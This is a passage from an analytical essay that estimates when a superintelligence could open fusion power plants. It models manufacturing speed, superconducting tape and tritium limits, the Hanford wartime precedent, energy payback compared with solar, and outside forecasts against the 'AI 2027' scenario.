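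| Case | Thinking | Making | Physical time | Lag | First net electricity if superintelligence arrives in April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 33 | 60 | 15 | 108 months | April 2037 |
| Free thinking only | 0 | 60 | 15 | 75 months | July 2034 |
| Free thinking, emergency construction, no permits | 0 | 12 | 15 | 27 months | July 2030 |

Thinking that takes no time saves almost three years, and faster construction saves another four. A superintelligence that could only think would therefore open a fusion plant in the mid-2030s, and one that also controlled a robot workforce could do it in a little over two years.

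In the emergency case, the plant opens seven months after the end of 2029, the latest date that fits the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. To meet that date, all the manufacturing would have to be done in five months, 12 times as fast as today. If manufacturing took no time at all, the plant would open in July 2029.

The next table changes one assumption of the emergency case at a time.

| Change | Lag | Date |
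|---|---|---|
| None | 27 months | July 2030 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast, instead of free | 30 months | October 2030 |
| Making 10 times as fast | 21 months | January 2030 |
| Making 2.5 times as fast | 39 months | July 2031 |
| Half the physical time | 19.5 months | December 2029 |
| Twice the physical time | 42 months | October 2031 |
| The first core fails and needs replacing | 42 months | October 2031 |
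| The usual queue for a grid connection | 48 to 72 months | April 2032 to April 2034 |

The row for a failed core assumes that the replacement takes half as much manufacturing as the whole plant, plus nine months for cooling, testing and bringing the power back up.

Across all the cases, manufacturing speed affects the date most. Manufacturing at five times today's pace saves 48 months. Beyond a speed-up of about four times, though, physical time exceeds manufacturing time, and faster factories help less and less. The date then depends mainly on how many times the builders have to repeat the cycle of building, cooling and testing. A superintelligence that got the core right at the first attempt would save more time than one that doubled the speed of its factories.

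The calculation also depends on how far along the plant is when superintelligence arrives. CFS hopes to start building ARC in late 2026 or 2027. If the design was fixed and a fifth of the manufacturing was done by April 2028, the emergency case would take about 22 months, slightly longer than the scenario's lag of 8 to 20 months. If superintelligence arrived in mid-2030 and ARC's builders had finished three of their five years of manufacturing, the remaining work would take about 14 months. That would be within the lag, but ordinary engineers would have done most of the work.

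### A fleet at 1 and 10 per cent

If ARC-size plants run 80 per cent of the time, 16 of them supply 1 per cent of American electricity and 157 supply 10 per cent. Each plant needs about 30,000 km of superconducting tape, so the smaller fleet needs 480,000 km and the larger one 4.7 million km.

Suppose tape makers have finished all their announced expansions by the time superintelligence arrives, so they start at 77,000 km a year. That is optimistic for 2028. If their output then doubles every d years, the total made after t years is

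tape made = 77,000 × (d ÷ 0.69) × (2^(t/d) − 1) km

The table adds 12 months for turning the last of the tape into magnets, assembling the last plant and starting it up. It also assumes that builders begin work on the whole fleet before the first plant has run.

| Tape output doubles every | 1% of US electricity | 10% of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 52 months (August 2032) | 119 months (March 2038) |
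| 1 year | 41 months (September 2031) | 77 months (September 2034) |
| 6 months | 32 months (December 2030) | 51 months (July 2032) |
| 3 months | 27 months (July 2030) | 34 months (February 2031) |

The one-year row matches the doubling time that Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate for a robot economy. In the three-month row, 16 plants would be ready before July 2030, so the time to build a first plant determines the date. No row reaches 1 per cent by the end of 2029.

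Building the whole fleet before the first plant has run saves time, but if the first plant's exhaust system turned out to be faulty, 156 others would have the same fault. A cautious government would wait for the first plant to run for some months. Ordering the other plants only then would delay the small fleet by more than two years. As a compromise, the government could make the tape and magnets at once and hold back the vessels and exhaust systems, which engineers are more likely to want to change.

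In the favourable tritium case, a plant needs 1 kg of tritium to start and then takes five months to breed enough to start another. In this case, tritium does not slow either fleet when tape output doubles every year, because the plants could breed fuel for new plants faster than the factories could supply magnets for them.

The middle case is much slower. Its plants run half the time, so supplying 1 per cent of American electricity takes 25 of them and 10 per cent takes 251. Each needs 3 kg of tritium to start, so the existing stock is enough for only ten, and the fleet can then double about every 18 months. Even if tape output doubled yearly, the fleet would supply 1 per cent after about 59 months, in March 2033, and 10 per cent after about ten years.

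Published estimates fall on both sides of this range. *MANTA* estimates that fuelling another plant would take six months, which is close to the favourable case. Its designers assumed a breeding ratio of 1.10, although they predict 1.15. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) proposes fuelling one or two pilot plants from ordinary fission reactors, then running them for maximum tritium instead of maximum power. The number of plants would then grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, so two plants would become 16 in about two years and 157 in a little over four.

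Older calculations were much less favourable. According to *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, Sawan and Abdou found that a plant would need a breeding ratio of about 1.5 to double its tritium in one year. If it burned only 1 per cent of the fuel it injected, it would need 2.6, which no blanket could reach. Expanding a fleet quickly therefore requires high burn-up or very quick processing. Better breeding does less to reduce the start-up inventory. *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* reports that, in one model of an ARC-like plant with spin-aligned fuel, raising the breeding ratio from 1.04 to 1.15 cut the minimum inventory only from 98 to 90 grams.

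The supply of enriched lithium is the limit most likely to delay these dates, because a growing fleet could not keep buying tritium, as a single plant could, and would have to breed it from lithium. Encouragingly, the *Yinsen* design has a calculated breeding ratio of about 1.1 with lithium enriched to only 30 per cent. Without such a blanket or a new separation industry, lack of enriched lithium would hold back the fleet, however quickly the tape factories grew.

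Ward and colleagues estimate how fast a fusion industry would grow under ordinary conditions. They assume that supplying a fifth of the world's primary energy requires about 10,000 plants, and that replacing worn-out plants requires 200 new ones a year. Reaching that rate from a few demonstration plants means doubling production seven or eight times, which they expect to take about two decades. The fission industry can build about ten plants a year today. If fusion plant production doubled every year, the same growth would take seven or eight years.

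*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds that supply chains, sites, permits and finance limit the rate of deployment even when fusion is cheap enough to compete. A special economic zone could remove the need for permits and a government could provide the finance, but the supply chain would still limit the rate.

### From Chicago to Hanford

The American plutonium programme of the Second World War is the best precedent for moving quickly from a physics experiment to an industrial plant. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium that never produced more than about 200 watts. The B Reactor started up at Hanford, Washington, on 26 September 1944, less than 22 months later. It was designed for 250 MW, over a million times Chicago Pile-1's peak output.

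Hanford's pace suggests that the 27-month emergency case for fusion is not absurdly fast. Like the robot economy in *AI 2027*, the wartime programme had political priority and almost unlimited money. Its managers also overlapped the steps, beginning work at Hanford before the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started in November 1943.

The builders of the B Reactor also included spare capacity. The physicists had asked for about 1,500 fuel channels, but engineers at the chemical company DuPont insisted on 2,004. Soon after the reactor started, its power fell because the reaction was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. The operators loaded fuel into the extra channels to make up for the xenon, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. A fusion plant with similar spare capacity might overcome an unexpected problem without needing a new core.

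In other ways fission was easier to scale up. Once a pile could sustain a chain reaction, engineers could raise its power mainly by improving the cooling and adding shielding. A tokamak that passes a gain of 1 must still reach a much higher gain, with a plasma that mostly heats itself. The B Reactor was also built mostly of graphite, aluminium tubes, steel and concrete, which American industry already made in bulk, and it needed no large vacuum vessel or magnets cooled to near absolute zero.

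The B Reactor also never had to produce electricity, only plutonium, and the Columbia River carried away its heat. America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, Shippingport, began supplying the grid in December 1957, 15 years after Fermi's experiment. That delay partly reflects lower urgency after the war, when coal was cheap, but a working reactor still shouldn't be treated as a working power station.

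Early fission plants also stopped often. *Yinsen* reports that American reactors ran 40 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and 1980s, compared with 90 per cent today. It considers it unreasonable to expect fusion to improve faster without "an Apollo program or Manhattan Project like campaign", which the emergency case resembles. But if the first fusion plants ran only 40 per cent of the time, supplying 1 per cent of American electricity would take 32 plants instead of 16, and nearly a million kilometres of tape.

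Nobody had tested graphite to the neutron doses it would receive at Hanford, but the government went ahead because it needed plutonium within months. The graphite swelled, and in 1946 the operators shut the B Reactor for about two years to preserve it. A government that wanted one fusion plant quickly could also build before testing its materials to the full dose, but it would have to expect similar interruptions.

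### How the scenario's authors could reply

Supporters of the *AI 2027* timeline could object that the emergency case describes one large tokamak, whereas a superintelligence would try many designs at once. If ten different machines each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one worked. Parallel projects would also remove much of the risk from a failed core, which adds 15 months in the table.

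But designs that share the same magnets, steel and plasma physics would tend to fail together. Ten ARC-size prototypes would also need 300,000 km of tape, which all the world's manufacturers would need about 23 months to make even if their output doubled every year. The AI could build smaller prototypes, or designs such as Helion's that need no superconducting tape, but there is weaker evidence that most such designs can hold a plasma long enough. Building in parallel therefore makes the emergency date more reliable but not much earlier.

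A better reply is that a superintelligence might find a much smaller machine that no human has thought of. Suppose it took 12 months to make at today's pace instead of 60, plus six months of physical time instead of 15. If the making went five times faster, the total would be a little over eight months, and the first plant would open in January 2029. The scenario could then be right about a first plant, and most of 2029 would be left for building more. Seventy years of human research has covered only a small part of the possible designs, and nobody can show that such a machine does not exist.

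Nobody can show that it exists either, and more intelligence cannot change whether it does. Some limits on size are known. Even a small plasma needs a thick blanket and shield to stop its neutrons, and shrinking a plant without reducing its power puts more neutrons and heat through each square metre of wall. *Yinsen*'s designers say that compact grid plants need more than about 5 MW of fusion power per square metre to pay for themselves. They chose 0.7 MW for *Yinsen* so that its vessel could last 20 years.

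Their own machine would supply about 25 MW of electricity from 130 MW of fusion power. A plant of that size could pass the one-plant test, perhaps sooner than ARC, and would not need its vessel regularly cut out and replaced. But at the 40 per cent running time its designers assume, supplying 1 per cent of American electricity would take about 500 of them.

Another possible objection is that five times today's speed is far too slow for factories that a superintelligence designs and robots run day and night. Today's factories spend much of their time waiting for deliveries, shift changes and decisions. If manufacturing ran at 20 times today's speed, the emergency case would take 18 months and open a plant in October 2029. The objection is fair, because the figure of five comes from projects that humans managed.

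However, the robots and factories have to exist before they can work at that speed. In the slowdown ending, robot production reaches a million a month only in the middle of 2028, and few of those robots would initially be equipped to weld vacuum vessels or coat superconducting tape. An average speed-up of 20 would therefore require a higher speed later to make up for the slow start. For a fleet, every company in the supply chain would need the same average speed-up, including the makers of the coating machines.

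### Why an automated economy might still choose solar

If the AI developed a working fusion design, it would still have to decide which power sources to build more of. When the goal is rapid economic growth, a useful way to compare them is energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it.

Fusion plants and today's solar panels have similar energy payback times. *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021) cites White and Kulcinski (2000), who calculated that a D-T plant would return about 27 times the energy invested in it. Over a life of 30 to 40 years, that means a payback time of 13 to 18 months, compared with about a year for solar farms.

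The larger difference is how soon each plant starts to return the energy used to build it. A solar farm can begin selling power when its first rows of panels are in place, but a tokamak produces nothing until workers have finished the last weld, cooled the magnets and run the plasma up to full power. In a growing economy this wait loses a lot of output, because the builders could have used the same energy to make something that was already producing more.

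If an economy spent all its energy on building more of one power source, its fastest possible growth rate g (per year) would follow from

g × payback time × e^(g × average wait) = 1

The average wait between spending energy on construction and getting the first power is roughly half the construction time, because builders spend the energy gradually. At growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g.

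| Power source | Payback time | Average wait | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels today | 1 year | 1 month | 9 months |
| Fusion plant built in three years | 1 year | 18 months | 17 months |
| Fusion plant built in one year | 1 year | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fusion plant built in one year with a tenth of the energy | 5 weeks | 6 months | 3 months |
| Solar panels designed for rapid copying | 10 days | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

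The last row draws on the earlier calculations for an automated economy. They include a design for thin panels that would last only about a year, with storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines, and a payback time of about ten days. Counting the factories and supply-chain delays gives a doubling time of 16 days. The design relies on solar cells that companies do not yet make at scale, so, like the smaller fusion machine, it is a claim about what advanced engineering could do.

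An AI could also redesign fusion plants to be built faster, and the fourth row allows for that. But even a plant that took almost no energy to build would slow growth if it took a year to finish. Solar panels are also small enough that factories can improve the design every few weeks, while fusion builders have to wait until a whole plant runs to learn from it.

An AI could still build some fusion plants because they work at night and in winter, or because a government might want them for prestige or for military bases. A shortage of land for solar panels would matter only once the economy was many times larger than today's. On this reasoning, a fusion programme in 2029 would do best to finish one plant and learn from it while solar panels supplied the growth.

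### What outside forecasters expect

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), which drew on more than 800 scientists and engineers, sets a target of a fusion pilot plant in the 2030s. Its goals are grouped into periods of two to three, three to five and five to ten years. The department's press release, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), gives the mid-2030s as the target for both pilot plants and commercial fusion power. That target is a little earlier than the April 2037 date calculated for today's pace, mainly because the calculation leaves out the head start of companies such as CFS.

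The roadmap schedules a source of fusion-like neutrons for testing materials in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. Until then, the U.S. Department of Energy plans to rely on simulations, fission reactors and particle beams. If a pilot plant opens in the mid-2030s, its designers will have had little or no data from that source. The builders at Hanford were in a similar position. The assumption that a first plant does not wait for materials tests is therefore less radical than it sounds.

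The mid-2030s date is a target that depends on money Congress has not yet provided. The roadmap does not commit the department to any funding, and the law firm Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026) notes that some of the roadmap's actions, including fusion demonstration programmes, may need further appropriations.

Fusion companies are somewhat more optimistic. In the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey of 56 companies, 71 per cent expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The article presents this as growing confidence, since just over two-thirds of 35 companies gave a similar answer in 2021.

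Compared with the previous year, however, confidence seems to have fallen. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* gives the 2025 survey results: 84 per cent expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s, and 53 per cent expected it by 2035. If the questions were the same, confidence fell by 13 percentage points, but the group of companies may also have changed, so this is weak evidence. All these companies are trying to attract investors, and they raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The dates they give are therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

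Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the predictions of many volunteers, also host questions about fusion. The wording of a question matters as much as the median predicted date, because a question about plasma gain could resolve years before any plant passes the one-plant test, and a question about the first fusion electricity on a grid could resolve after a pulse lasting less than a second.

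These roadmaps and surveys do not cover what would happen if superintelligence arrived first. They are therefore most useful for estimating when a plant would open without it, though some forecasters may already have allowed for faster AI. Forecasters could isolate the effect of superintelligence by giving two dates for the same test, one assuming it arrives in 2030 and one assuming it does not arrive before 2050. The difference would show how much they think a superintelligence could speed up the work.
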